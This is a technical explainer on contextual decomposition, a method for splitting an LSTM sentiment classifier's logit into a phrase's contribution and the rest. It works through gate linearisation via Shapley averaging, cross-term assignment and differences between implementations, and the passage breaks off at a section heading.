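# Contextual decomposition: splitting an LSTM's prediction into the contribution of a phrase and of everything else

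## LSTMs and the problem of crediting a phrase

Contextual decomposition (CD) is an algorithm for explaining individual predictions of a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of neural network that processes text one word at a time. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced it in *Beyond Word Importance* and illustrated it with the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review. The phrase is negative, although "favorite" alone is strongly positive. Someone checking a sentiment classifier would want to know how the network reaches a negative prediction. It may treat "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as cancelling it, or it may treat "favorite" itself as negative.

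Contextual decomposition (CD) takes a trained LSTM, an input text and a phrase that the analyst picks. For each class, it splits the network's score exactly into two parts. The inside part, β, is the contribution of the phrase. The outside part, γ, is the contribution of everything else, including most interactions between the phrase and the words around it. CD doesn't require retraining the network or changing it in any other way.

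LSTMs were standard in language processing when the method appeared, and Murdoch and colleagues called them a "basic building block". Transformers, which relate all the words of a text to one another directly instead of passing a state from word to word, have since replaced LSTMs in the leading models. *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* (2021) listed a transformer classifier among the typical models for text classification datasets, including Yelp reviews. Researchers' findings with CD are therefore mostly about networks from 2018 to 2020.

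### How an LSTM turns a sentence into a prediction

A network computes with numbers, so each word first becomes a vector, its embedding: a list of perhaps 300 numbers that training adjusts. Call the embeddings of a text with $T$ words $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The LSTM goes through them in order and maintains two further vectors. The cell state $c_t$ is its memory after word $t$. The hidden state $h_t$ is a filtered copy of that memory, which the network uses both for its output and as an input to the next step. Both start at zero, and at each step the network computes

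$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$c_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t$$

Here $o_t$, $f_t$ and $i_t$ are the output, forget and input gates, and $g_t$ is the candidate update. The matrices $W_o, W_f, W_i, W_g$ weight the current word, the matrices $V_o, V_f, V_i, V_g$ weight the previous hidden state, and the vectors $b_o, b_f, b_i, b_g$ are intercepts (constant terms that most papers call "biases"). The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

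Murdoch (2019) points out in *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* that most of the intuition comes from the fifth equation. A forget gate near 0 erases an entry of the old memory and one near 1 preserves it, while the input gate controls how much of the candidate update enters. When the LSTM reads "favorite", the previous hidden state carries information about "used to be my", and the input gate and the candidate update each depend on both that state and the new word. Their product therefore mixes the influence of the earlier words with that of "favorite". This mixing lets an LSTM learn that praise after "used to be" counts against a restaurant, but it also makes it hard to say which word contributed what.

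After the last word, a linear layer with matrix $W$ converts the final hidden state into one raw score per class. The score $W_k h_T$, with $W_k$ the $k$-th row of $W$, is the logit of class $k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(W_k h_T)}{\sum_j \exp(W_j h_T)}$$

CD works on the logits. It splits $h_T$ into $\beta_T + \gamma_T$, so $W_k h_T = W_k\beta_T + W_k\gamma_T$. Murdoch and colleagues interpret $W_k\beta_T$ as they would a coefficient in logistic regression.

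### The two sentiment datasets

Much of the early evidence comes from LSTMs that classify reviews as positive or negative. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) is the more informative dataset because it has labels for phrases as well as whole sentences. For *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) parsed 11,855 sentences from movie reviews and collected sentiment labels for all 215,154 distinct phrases in the parse trees. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. They saw the phrases in random order so that the text following a phrase would not influence its label. An SST label is thus a judgement of the phrase by itself, which is close to what the inside part of CD is meant to measure in a network.

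The binary version of SST has 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for validation and 1,821 for testing. Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM reached 87.2% accuracy on it, compared with 83.2% for a logistic regression on individual words. Word order and interactions therefore added about four percentage points, which gives a rough bound on how much an account that ignores them could miss.

Yelp review polarity is far larger and has no phrase labels. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) built it from customer reviews in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, with 560,000 for training and 38,000 for testing. Reviews with one or two stars are labeled negative, and those with four or five are labeled positive (the original description gives "3 and 4" for positive, apparently a slip). The reviews average 160 words, but to save computation, Murdoch and colleagues computed explanations only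 for a random subset of reviews with at most 40 words, so their Yelp results cover unusually short reviews.

### Scoring one word at a time

Most earlier ways of explaining an LSTM give every word a score. Four of them recur as rivals to CD.

Gradient times input multiplies each word's embedding by the derivative of the output with respect to that embedding and adds up the entries. In a linear model, this equals weight times value. In a network, it can fail badly where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the method assigns $x$ zero credit.

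Integrated gradients is their remedy. It averages the derivative along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the two outputs. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings as the baseline. Murdoch and colleagues instead settled on a string of periods, after much trial and correspondence with the method's inventors. The choice of baseline therefore matters, and so does the choice of path. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each of these results fixes the path in advance.

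The most direct test is leave one out, or occlusion, which blanks out a word, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set the word's embedding to zero and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. An analyst can blank out a whole phrase just as easily. But a sentence with a word blanked out may be unlike anything in the training data, so some of the change may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from the missing word.

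Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) designed it for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP divides each unit's relevance among its inputs, typically in proportion to what each input added to the unit, and keeps the total the same from layer to layer. An LSTM complicates this because a gate multiplies a signal, and there is no obvious way to divide the relevance of a product between its factors. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) gave all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, arguing that the gate has already had its effect by scaling the signal in the forward pass.

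The methods also differ in how much computation they need. According to *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019), gradient times input and LRP score all the words with one forward and one backward pass, while leave-one-out and CD need a forward pass for each word.

### Why summed word scores miss "not good"

The obvious way to score a phrase with a word-level method is to add up the scores of its words, as Murdoch and colleagues did for most of the methods they compared with their own. In an invented example where positive scores are favourable, "good" scores 2, "bad" scores −2, "not good" scores −2 and "not bad" scores 1. Adding fixed word scores, as a linear model does, cannot produce both phrase scores, because "not" would have to score −4 in "not good" and +3 in "not bad".

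Word-level methods for LSTMs avoid the contradiction because they can give a word different scores in different sentences. In the 2017 heat maps of Arras and colleagues, for instance, "not" counted as evidence for the class "very negative" before "funny" or "good", and as evidence against it before "horrible". The scores for "not" and "good" can therefore add up to the right total for "not good", but many pairs of scores have that total. If the total is −2, the scores could be −4 and 2, 0 and −2, or −1 and −1, and only the first pair agrees with what the network does with "good" alone. These methods have no separate score for the joint effect of the two words, so they have to include it in the score of one word or the other.

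Where it goes depends on the method. Suppose a gate with value 0.5 multiplies a signal with value 4, and the output is their product, 2. Setting either one to zero makes the output zero, so the entire output is a joint effect. Applying the four definitions to this product gives:

| Method | Credit to gate | Credit to signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1 | 1 | 2 |
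| Leave one out | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each of these rows is defensible, but none shows that the two factors acted together. Sundararajan and colleagues say that they did not address interactions between inputs. This is a serious gap for an LSTM because, as Murdoch argues, interactions are what distinguish it from a linear model. Leave-one-out does somewhat better because it can blank out "not good" as a unit. However, its score still includes the phrase's interactions with the rest of the review, so it does not isolate the phrase's own contribution.

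### Cell decomposition, the direct predecessor

CD grew out of an earlier method that did exploit the structure of the LSTM. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, started from the observation that the cell update is already a sum. Substituting the equation for $c_t$ into itself, step after step, gives

$$c_T = \sum_{j=1}^{T} e_j, \qquad e_j = \Big(\prod_{m=j+1}^{T} f_m\Big) \odot i_j \odot g_j$$

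The term $e_j$ is what the network wrote into memory at word $j$, shrunk by every forget gate that came afterwards. The remaining obstacle is the tanh in the equation for the hidden state, because the tanh of a sum is not the sum of the tanhs. Murdoch and Szlam add the terms in word order and credit each word with the change it causes:

$$s_{k,j} = W_k\Big(o_T \odot \Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{j} e_m\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{m=1}^{j-1} e_m\Big)\Big]\Big)$$

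In the sum of $s_{k,1}, \dots, s_{k,T}$, each intermediate tanh appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. This leaves $W_k(o_T \odot \tanh(c_T)) = W_k h_T$, which is exactly the logit. The original paper uses an equivalent product of exponentials, with one factor per word. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, describe the score as a gain in "net load", meaning how much more of the memory survives to the end and counts towards the class after the LSTM reads word $j$.

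To test the scores, Murdoch and Szlam searched for phrases with consistently high scores and built a crude classifier from them. It looks for each phrase in a review, in ranked order, and returns the class of the first match. It reached 86.5% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM, and 76.2% on SST, compared with 87.3%. With gradient scores, the same procedure reached only 65.0% on Yelp and 68.0% on SST. So the scores capture much of what the LSTM has learned, but the classifier ignores the words around a match. It labelled one rave review negative because it found "mess" in the reviewer's description of the film as a "gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess".

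Two features of the method keep it from scoring phrases properly. The first is that it credits words in a fixed order. If two words each contribute 1 to a memory with a single entry, the first word gets tanh(1) − tanh(0), about 0.76, and the second gets tanh(2) − tanh(1), about 0.20, even though they did the same thing. CD instead averages over all orders, an average known in game theory as the Shapley value.

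The other is that $e_j$ also depends on the words before word $j$. It contains the gate $i_j$ and the update $g_j$, which both depend on $h_{j-1}$, and $h_{j-1}$ carries information from all the earlier words. The term for "favorite" already has "used to be my" mixed into it, and no later step can separate them. CD instead splits the hidden state and the cell state into an inside part and an outside part at every word, before the gates multiply them together.

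## Turning a gate's nonlinearity into a sum

Splitting a state into an inside part and an outside part is easy wherever the network only multiplies by a matrix, because $V(\beta+\gamma) = V\beta + V\gamma$. The sigmoids and tanhs are harder. When the LSTM computes its candidate update, tanh acts on the sum of four terms: the current word's $W_g x_t$, the inside part $V_g\beta_{t-1}$ of the previous hidden state, the outside part $V_g\gamma_{t-1}$, and the intercept $b_g$. The result is one number for each entry of the vector, and there is no obvious way to say how much of that number came from the phrase in focus. CD has to turn it back into a sum, with one share for each term:

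$$\tanh\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{\tanh}(y_i)$$

Tanh acts on each entry separately, so a rule for ordinary numbers is enough. $N$ only ranges from 2 to 4. Murdoch and colleagues call this step linearisation.

### Averaging over orders

Cell decomposition adds terms to the tanh in word order and credits each with the change it causes. Word order suits the contents of the memory, but the terms inside a gate are all summed at once, so putting the intercept before the current word is as arbitrary as putting it after. Yet the order changes the shares a great deal, as an example with $y_1 = 2$ and $y_2 = -1$ shows. The total to divide is $\tanh(1)$, about 0.76.

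| Order | Share of $y_1 = 2$ | Share of $y_2 = -1$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ first | 0.96 | −0.20 | 0.76 |
| $y_2$ first | 1.52 | −0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average of the two | 1.24 | −0.48 | 0.76 |

Murdoch and colleagues take the average over all orders. Let $\pi$ be one of the $N!$ possible orders and $P_\pi(k)$ the set of terms that come before $y_k$ in it. Then

$$L_{\tanh}(y_k) = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[\tanh\Big(y_k + \sum_{j\in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{j\in P_\pi(k)} y_j\Big)\Big]$$

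With two terms there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

$$L_{\tanh}(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change from adding $y_1$ alone, and the second is the change from adding it when $y_2$ is already there. CD uses this two-term version for $\tanh(c_t)$ because the cell state has only an inside part and an outside part.

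### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced this kind of average in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Let $v(S)$ be what the players in a set $S$ can earn together, with $v(\varnothing) = 0$. The Shapley value of player $k$ is

$$\varphi_k = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_\pi(k)\cup\{k\}) - v(P_\pi(k))\big]$$

If the players join one at a time, $\varphi_k$ is the average amount that player $k$ adds to the value on joining, taken over all possible orders. CD's rule is the case where the players are the terms $y_j$ and $v(S) = \tanh(\sum_{j\in S} y_j)$, so a term that has not yet joined counts as zero.

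The Shapley value is the only division with all of these properties. The shares add up to the total. Two players who would add the same amount to every group get the same share, and a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If the players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of their shares from each game.

These properties hold inside one gate, but not for the network as a whole. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, write that the averaging corresponds to calculating Shapley values, whereas Murdoch and colleagues call it an approximation to them. Both can be right, because averaging over all orders gives exact Shapley values for a single tanh, but chaining many such splits does not give the Shapley values of the words in a sentence. Calculating those exactly would mean treating the words as the players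 and running the network on every subset of them, of which a 20-word sentence has more than a million.

CD keeps this computation small because no gate has more than four players, and four players form only 16 subsets. However, it has to start again for each phrase. The documentation of diagnnose, a software library by Jumelet and Hupkes, describes the same trade-off. Carrying a separate contribution for every input through the network takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and quickly becomes infeasible above ten. Tracking only two contributions, one from a single input and one from all the others combined, takes polynomial time.

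### Shares outside the range of tanh

In the example, $y_1 = 2$ gets a share of 1.24, although tanh never exceeds 1. The excess comes from the ordering in which $y_2$ is added first. In that ordering, $y_2$ brings tanh to −0.76, and adding $y_1$ raises it to +0.76, a gain of 1.52. With two terms, a share can get arbitrarily close to 1.5 when $y_1$ is very large and $y_2 = -y_1/2$.

A share can therefore fall outside the activation's range. A sigmoid gate's value lies between 0 and 1, but the phrase's share of a forget gate can be negative, which means that the phrase pushed the gate towards closing. When CD multiplies a negative share by the old memory, the product has the opposite sign to that memory.

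The shares also depend on one another. Keep $y_1$ at 2 but change $y_2$ from −1 to +1, and the share of $y_1$ falls from 1.24 to 0.60. Now the two terms push in the same direction, into the region where tanh flattens out, so each adds less once the other is there. With $y_2 = 5$ the share falls further, to 0.48, which is half of $\tanh(2)$: $y_1$ earns its full 0.96 when it goes first and almost nothing when it goes second. (Saturated gates like this one are a suspected cause of some of CD's failures on tasks with known answers.)

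So the inside part of a phrase still depends on the surrounding words, even though CD is meant to isolate what comes solely from the phrase. CD assigns the cross-terms between phrase and context to the outside part, but the context has already affected the size of the phrase's share before any multiplication. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) traces the dependence to this formula and argues that a phrase's score should not vary with its context.

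The same behaviour explains why Jumelet and colleagues found the word "linearizing" slightly confusing, because the functions $L$ are still nonlinear. Doubling $y_1$ from 2 to 4, with $y_2$ at −1, raises its share only from 1.24 to 1.38. In most of mathematics, linearising a function means replacing it with its tangent. Near zero, the tangent of tanh is the line $z$, which would give the two terms shares of 2 and −1 and a total of 1 instead of 0.76. CD instead keeps tanh and divides up its value, so the result is linear only in that it is a sum. Jumelet and colleagues prefer to speak of factorised activation functions, though that term suggests a product.

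### The constant in the sigmoid

Three of the four gate equations use the sigmoid, which is a rescaled and shifted tanh:

$$\sigma(z) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(z/2)$$

The rescaling causes no difficulty, but the shift does. Whatever order the terms are added in, the successive differences add up to the final value minus the starting value. For tanh the starting value is $\tanh(0) = 0$, so the shares add up to $\tanh(\sum y_i)$. For the sigmoid it is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so the shares add up to $\sigma(\sum y_i) - 0.5$. The remaining 0.5 is present even when every term is zero, so it isn't due to any of them, but it has to be assigned to one of them if the shares are to add up to the gate.

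Murdoch and colleagues say only that the sigmoid's rule follows analogously. The code is explicit, however. INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a repository from the University of Southern California, includes an implementation of CD that carries Murdoch's copyright notice from 2018. Before it splits a gate, this code adds the current word's term to the inside term if the word belongs to the phrase, and to the outside term if it doesn't. That leaves three terms. Writing $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $b$ for the inside term, the outside term and the intercept as they enter the gate, the code computes

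$$L_\sigma(b) = \sigma(b)$$
$$L_\sigma(\beta) = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+b) - \sigma(b)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\beta+\gamma+b) - \sigma(\gamma+b)\big]$$
$$L_\sigma(\gamma) = \sigma(\beta+\gamma+b) - L_\sigma(\beta) - L_\sigma(b)$$

The intercept's share is $\sigma(b)$, which includes the constant $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. For example, when $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = -1$ and $b = 1$, the gate's value is 0.88. The intercept contributes 0.73, the phrase 0.30 and the rest of the sentence −0.15.

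Jumelet and Hupkes's library, diagnnose, instead adds the nonlinearity's value at zero to the outside part when a word is in focus. According to its documentation, this value has to go to one of the parts because otherwise the contributions don't sum to the full output.

The choice of where to assign the constant can determine whether a phrase's contribution stays in memory. Suppose all the inputs to a forget gate are zero, so the gate's value is 0.5, and the old memory has an inside part of 1. Under the rules of Murdoch and colleagues, inside memory multiplied by the intercept's share counts as inside, and inside memory multiplied by an outside share counts as outside. The inside part passed to the next step is therefore 0.5 if the constant is assigned to the intercept and 0 if it is assigned to the outside part, even though the network's computation is the same in both cases.

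### Should the intercept always come first?

The formulas above also restrict the order of the terms. Three terms have six possible orders, but the code uses only the two in which the intercept comes first. Murdoch and colleagues adopted this restriction because they "saw improvements" with it, but they give no figures. Jin and colleagues print the same three-term formula when they describe CD.

When the intercept's place is fixed at the start, the phrase and the rest of the sentence divide only what they add to it, $\sigma(\beta+\gamma+b) - \sigma(b)$. One argument for this is that the intercept belongs to the trained network and is the same for every input, so a calculation that starts without it describes a gate that the network never uses.

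Jumelet and colleagues object that always putting the intercept first makes its share independent of the size of the other terms, and so gives it relatively more credit. Suppose the inside term, the outside term and the intercept are all 1, so the tanh of their sum is 0.995. Averaging over all six orders gives each term 0.33, but putting the intercept first gives it 0.76 and the other two 0.12 each.

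The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the signs of the terms. When all the terms have the same sign, tanh flattens as they accumulate, so a term gets the most credit when it comes first. When the signs differ, coming first can lower a term's credit. In the two-term example, an intercept of 2 beside another term of −1 would get 0.96 in first place but 1.24 on average. In practice the inflation seems to dominate, at least in the LSTM language model that Jumelet and colleagues studied, where keeping the intercept first generally lowered the contributions of the words. They noticed the issue only after peer review, and switching to all orders changed their figures on verb agreement but not their qualitative conclusions.

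Which rule is better probably depends on what the analyst wants to know. Jumelet and colleagues wanted to know how much of a prediction comes from defaults built into the intercepts, and a rule that favours intercepts is poorly suited to that. Favouring intercepts matters less when scoring phrases in a review. But the only support for the restriction in that setting is an improvement that Murdoch and colleagues mention in passing, and scores that look better may not reflect the network more faithfully.

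### An exact total and a conventional division

The shares that CD assigns to a gate's terms add up exactly to the gate's value. In every order of the terms, the intermediate values cancel, and the sigmoid's constant goes to one of the terms. The average of these exact sums is also exact. Each share is also meant to be the right amount of credit for its term, but algebra cannot establish this, because many other divisions have the same sum.

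The value $\tanh(2+1) \approx 0.995$ can be split exactly between its two terms in several ways. CD assigns 0.599 to the 2 and 0.396 to the 1. Putting the larger term first gives 0.964 and 0.031, and putting it second gives 0.233 and 0.762. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline divides the value in proportion to the terms, giving 0.663 and 0.332.

The split also depends on what counts as one term. Suppose a tanh has three inputs: 1 from the phrase's earlier words, 1 from its current word, and −1 from outside the phrase. If the first two are separate players, as in the formulas that Murdoch and colleagues published, their combined contribution is 1.34. If they are added into a single term of 2, as in the code in INK Lab's repository, the contribution is 1.24. The Shapley value is unique only after one has chosen the players and defined what it means for a player to be absent.

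Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, trained a one-layer LSTM language model on Wikipedia text and compared the sum of CD's two parts with the true logits. The mean error was below 0.001% of the logit vector's length. Since the identity is exact, such a small error probably comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, although they treat CD as a close approximation.

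A check of this kind can catch coding mistakes, such as a missing 0.5. A comment in INK Lab's copy of CD recommends it as a sanity check, and diagnnose has an option to run it at every operation. But the check cannot detect errors in how credit is divided. The CD code computes each gate's outside share by subtraction, so the total stays the same even if the inside share is wrong.

The appendix of Saphra and Lopez happens to contain an example. Their two-term formula for the sigmoid has a misprint, with $\sigma(y_1)$ where $\sigma(y_2)$ should stand:

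$$L_\sigma(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[(\sigma(y_1) - \sigma(0)) + (\sigma(y_2+y_1) - \sigma(y_1))\big]$$

Here $\sigma(y_1)$ cancels, so both terms get half of $\sigma(y_1+y_2) - \sigma(0)$, however different they are. The formula also leaves out the constant. If a programmer restored the constant but kept the misprint, the parts would add up exactly even though the division of credit was meaningless.

Saphra and Lopez acknowledge that their error figure does not capture mistakes in dividing credit between the phrase and its interactions with the other words. For instance, changing the words outside the phrase might change the phrase's own score, when most of that change should appear in the outside part.

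## Carrying the two parts through the LSTM, step by step

Once every gate is a sum of shares, the rest of CD is multiplication and sorting. At every word, CD multiplies out the shares in the cell update and decides for each resulting product, or cross-term, whether it belongs to the phrase in focus. It carries forward two parts of the hidden state and two parts of the cell state:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta_t^c + \gamma_t^c$$

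The superscript $c$ marks the cell. In what follows, the phrase runs from word $q$ to word $r$ of a text with $T$ words.

### Placing the current word

All four parts start at zero, as the LSTM's own states do in a sentiment classifier. For a language model, Jumelet and colleagues instead started from the state the model reaches after a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker, which gave better results than zeros. They put that whole state in the outside part.

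At word $t$, the input gate adds up the word's term $W_i x_t$, the two parts of the previous hidden state and the intercept $b_i$. If the word lies in the phrase, CD adds its term to the inside term, and otherwise to the outside term:

| | Inside term | Outside term | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word in the phrase ($q \le t \le r$) | $V_i\beta_{t-1} + W_i x_t$ | $V_i\gamma_{t-1}$ | $b_i$ |
| Any other word | $V_i\beta_{t-1}$ | $V_i\gamma_{t-1} + W_i x_t$ | $b_i$ |

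Linearisation then splits the gate into one share per term, $i_t = i_t^\beta + i_t^\gamma + i_t^b$. The forget gate $f_t$ and the candidate update $g_t$ split in the same way.

Before word $q$, the inside part is exactly zero because no word has entered it, CD gives a zero term a zero share, and every product that CD counts as inside has a factor from the phrase. The outside part is therefore the LSTM's entire state until the phrase begins.

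Arras and colleagues changed one line of the released implementation to exclude the index marking the end of the phrase, and this consistently improved CD's results in their experiments.

### The fifteen cross-terms

The new cell state is $f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$. In the first product, three shares of the forget gate meet two parts of the old memory, which gives six cross-terms. In the second, three shares of the input gate meet three shares of the candidate, which gives nine. Each cell of this table is one of the fifteen, with the side to which the 2018 rule assigns it:

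| Gate's share from | Forget gate × $\beta_{t-1}^c$ | Forget gate × $\gamma_{t-1}^c$ | Input gate × $g_t^\beta$ | Input gate × $g_t^\gamma$ | Input gate × $g_t^b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | inside | outside | inside | outside | inside |
| Context | outside | outside | outside | outside | outside |
| Intercept | inside | outside | inside | outside | outside |

A cross-term counts as inside if at least one of its factors comes from the phrase and neither comes from the context. Five of the fifteen qualify. Adding them up gives the inside part of the new memory:

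$$\beta_t^c = (f_t^\beta + f_t^b)\odot\beta_{t-1}^c + i_t^\beta\odot(g_t^\beta + g_t^b) + i_t^b\odot g_t^\beta$$

The other ten make up the outside part:

$$\gamma_t^c = f_t^\gamma\odot\beta_{t-1}^c + f_t\odot\gamma_{t-1}^c + i_t^\gamma\odot g_t + (i_t^\beta + i_t^b)\odot g_t^\gamma + i_t^b\odot g_t^b$$

Since every cross-term appears once, the two parts add up to $c_t$.

The count of fifteen comes from Jumelet and colleagues. Murdoch and colleagues use the same sorting rule but give the word a separate share, which makes four shares per gate and 24 cross-terms. When the word is in the phrase, 11 of those cross-terms count as inside.

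Murdoch et al. derive their equations for a word inside the phrase and give a general formula for both cases in an appendix. The appendix formula has errors: the condition meant to pick out words outside the phrase reads $t > q, t < r$, which picks out words within it, and an unclosed bracket makes it unclear which terms another condition applies to. The version in Murdoch's thesis has further errors, such as $V_f x_t$ instead of $W_f x_t$. The equations in the main text are therefore a safer basis for implementing CD. One pair of equations covers both cases if the word's contribution is first added to the inside term when the word is in the phrase and to the outside term when it is not.

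### One product in numbers

Suppose that for one memory entry the input gate is 0.9, with shares of 0.3 from the phrase, 0.2 from the context and 0.4 from the intercept. The candidate update is 0.2, with shares of 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1. The LSTM writes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 into memory. Multiplying out the shares gives nine numbers:

| Input gate's share | Candidate: phrase 0.5 | Candidate: context −0.4 | Candidate: intercept 0.1 |
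|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| Context 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| Intercept 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.16 | 0.04 |

The inside cross-terms are 0.15, 0.03 and 0.20, which add up to 0.38. The other six add up to −0.20. Under CD, the phrase therefore adds 0.38 to this entry and everything else subtracts 0.20.

The largest inside cross-term, 0.20, comes from the intercept's share of the gate. The intercept partly opens the gate whatever the text, and the phrase's candidate passes through that opening. If CD left out products with intercepts, it would credit the phrase only with the 0.15 that passes through the part of the gate the phrase itself opened.

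The −0.20 is the sum of −0.02 from the two cross-terms that join phrase and context (−0.12 + 0.10), −0.22 from the context alone or with an intercept (−0.08 + 0.02 − 0.16), and 0.04 from the two intercepts together. If the context were the phrase in focus, with the same shares, its inside part would be −0.22 rather than −0.20. The outside part is a remainder, and in general it differs from the score that CD would give the other words. For the same reason, the inside scores of two phrases that together cover a text need not add up to the logit.

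### Why mixed products count as outside

Murdoch and colleagues define the inside part as what comes solely from the phrase, so any cross-term with a factor from the context goes in the outside part. Otherwise the joint effect of "used to be" and "favorite" could make the score of "favorite" negative even if the network treats the word alone as praise. Someone who wants to include the joint effect can choose a phrase that contains all of these words, because the products between them then count as inside.

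Jumelet and colleagues accept that crediting mixed products entirely to the phrase would be incorrect, but they argue that discarding them loses relevant information. Their example is a language model choosing between a singular and a plural verb. The correct form depends only on the subject, but when the model should use that information depends on the words in between. Under the 2018 rule, the part those words play in releasing the subject's information counts as outside the phrase. Jumelet and colleagues instead count a mixed product as inside when the phrase supplies the signal and the context supplies only the gate.

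The two positions fit different tasks. In a sentiment classifier, the context often changes a phrase's contribution, and the analyst wants to see that contribution before the change. In verb agreement, the context mostly determines when the LSTM uses information it has already stored, so excluding the context's effect can hide that information.

### When two intercepts meet

The product $i_t^b \odot g_t^b$ has no factor from the phrase or the context. The LSTM adds it to memory at every step, whatever the word. Murdoch and colleagues count it as part of the contribution from outside the phrase, so a phrase whose terms are all zero gets a score of exactly zero.

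The code in INK Lab's repository instead counts this product as inside at every word of the phrase and outside at all other words. Jumelet and colleagues attribute this variant to Singh, Murdoch and Yu's *Hierarchical Interpretations for Neural Network Predictions* (2018). In the example above, it would change the split from 0.38 and −0.20 to 0.42 and −0.24.

The difference is easiest to see when the phrase in focus is the entire text, so that no words are outside it. Under the variant, the phrase then gets the whole logit except for the output layer's intercept, because nothing ever enters the outside part. Under the 2018 rule, the first word already leaves a product of intercepts in the outside part of the memory. That part flows into the hidden state and enters the gates at the next word, where CD treats it as context. As a result, CD assigns some of the logit to the outside part.

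Singh and colleagues needed the scores to reach the full prediction because their method joins words into larger and larger groups until the group is the whole text. They list CD's convergence to the final prediction, when every unit is in the group, as an advantage. However, under the variant, a word with an all-zero embedding can still get a nonzero score, even though it adds nothing to any gate. The 2018 rule seems safer for comparing phrases of different lengths, since the variant adds another product of intercepts with each extra word, but the variant is more natural for dividing up a whole prediction.

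### From the memory to the hidden state

The new memory now has two parts, and the LSTM applies tanh to their sum. CD splits the result with the two-term formula and multiplies both shares by the output gate:

$$\beta_t = o_t\odot L_{\tanh}(\beta_t^c), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t\odot L_{\tanh}(\gamma_t^c)$$

These two vectors go into the gates at word $t+1$, and the cycle repeats.

CD splits every gate except the output gate, although the output gate depends on the context as much as the others do. Murdoch and colleagues say they could have split it like the forget gate but found that this "did not produce improved results". They give no figures for the comparison.

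Splitting the output gate instead of leaving it whole can change a score considerably. Suppose the output gate is 0.9, with shares of 0.1 from the phrase, 0.3 from the context and 0.5 from the intercept, and the inside share of the tanh is 0.6. If the gate is left whole, the inside part of the hidden state is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the gate is split by the same rule as the forget gate, the inside part is (0.1 + 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.36, and the remaining 0.18 counts as outside.

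So CD treats the context's influence differently at the forget and output gates. When a context word closes the forget gate on the phrase's memory, CD records the loss in the outside part, but when the same word closes the output gate, the phrase's own score shrinks and CD doesn't record that loss in the outside part. At the output gate, CD in effect follows the LRP rule that gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate.

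A whole gate multiplies both parts of an entry by the same positive number, so it cannot change the sign of either part or the ratio between them. It can still change a phrase's total score considerably, because the output gate differs from entry to entry and so weights some entries more than others.

Later implementations differ on whether to split the output gate. Jumelet and colleagues split it. In INK Lab's repository, the lines that split the gate are commented out in the copy of CD, but the code for the later variant by Jin and colleagues does split it.

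### After the phrase ends

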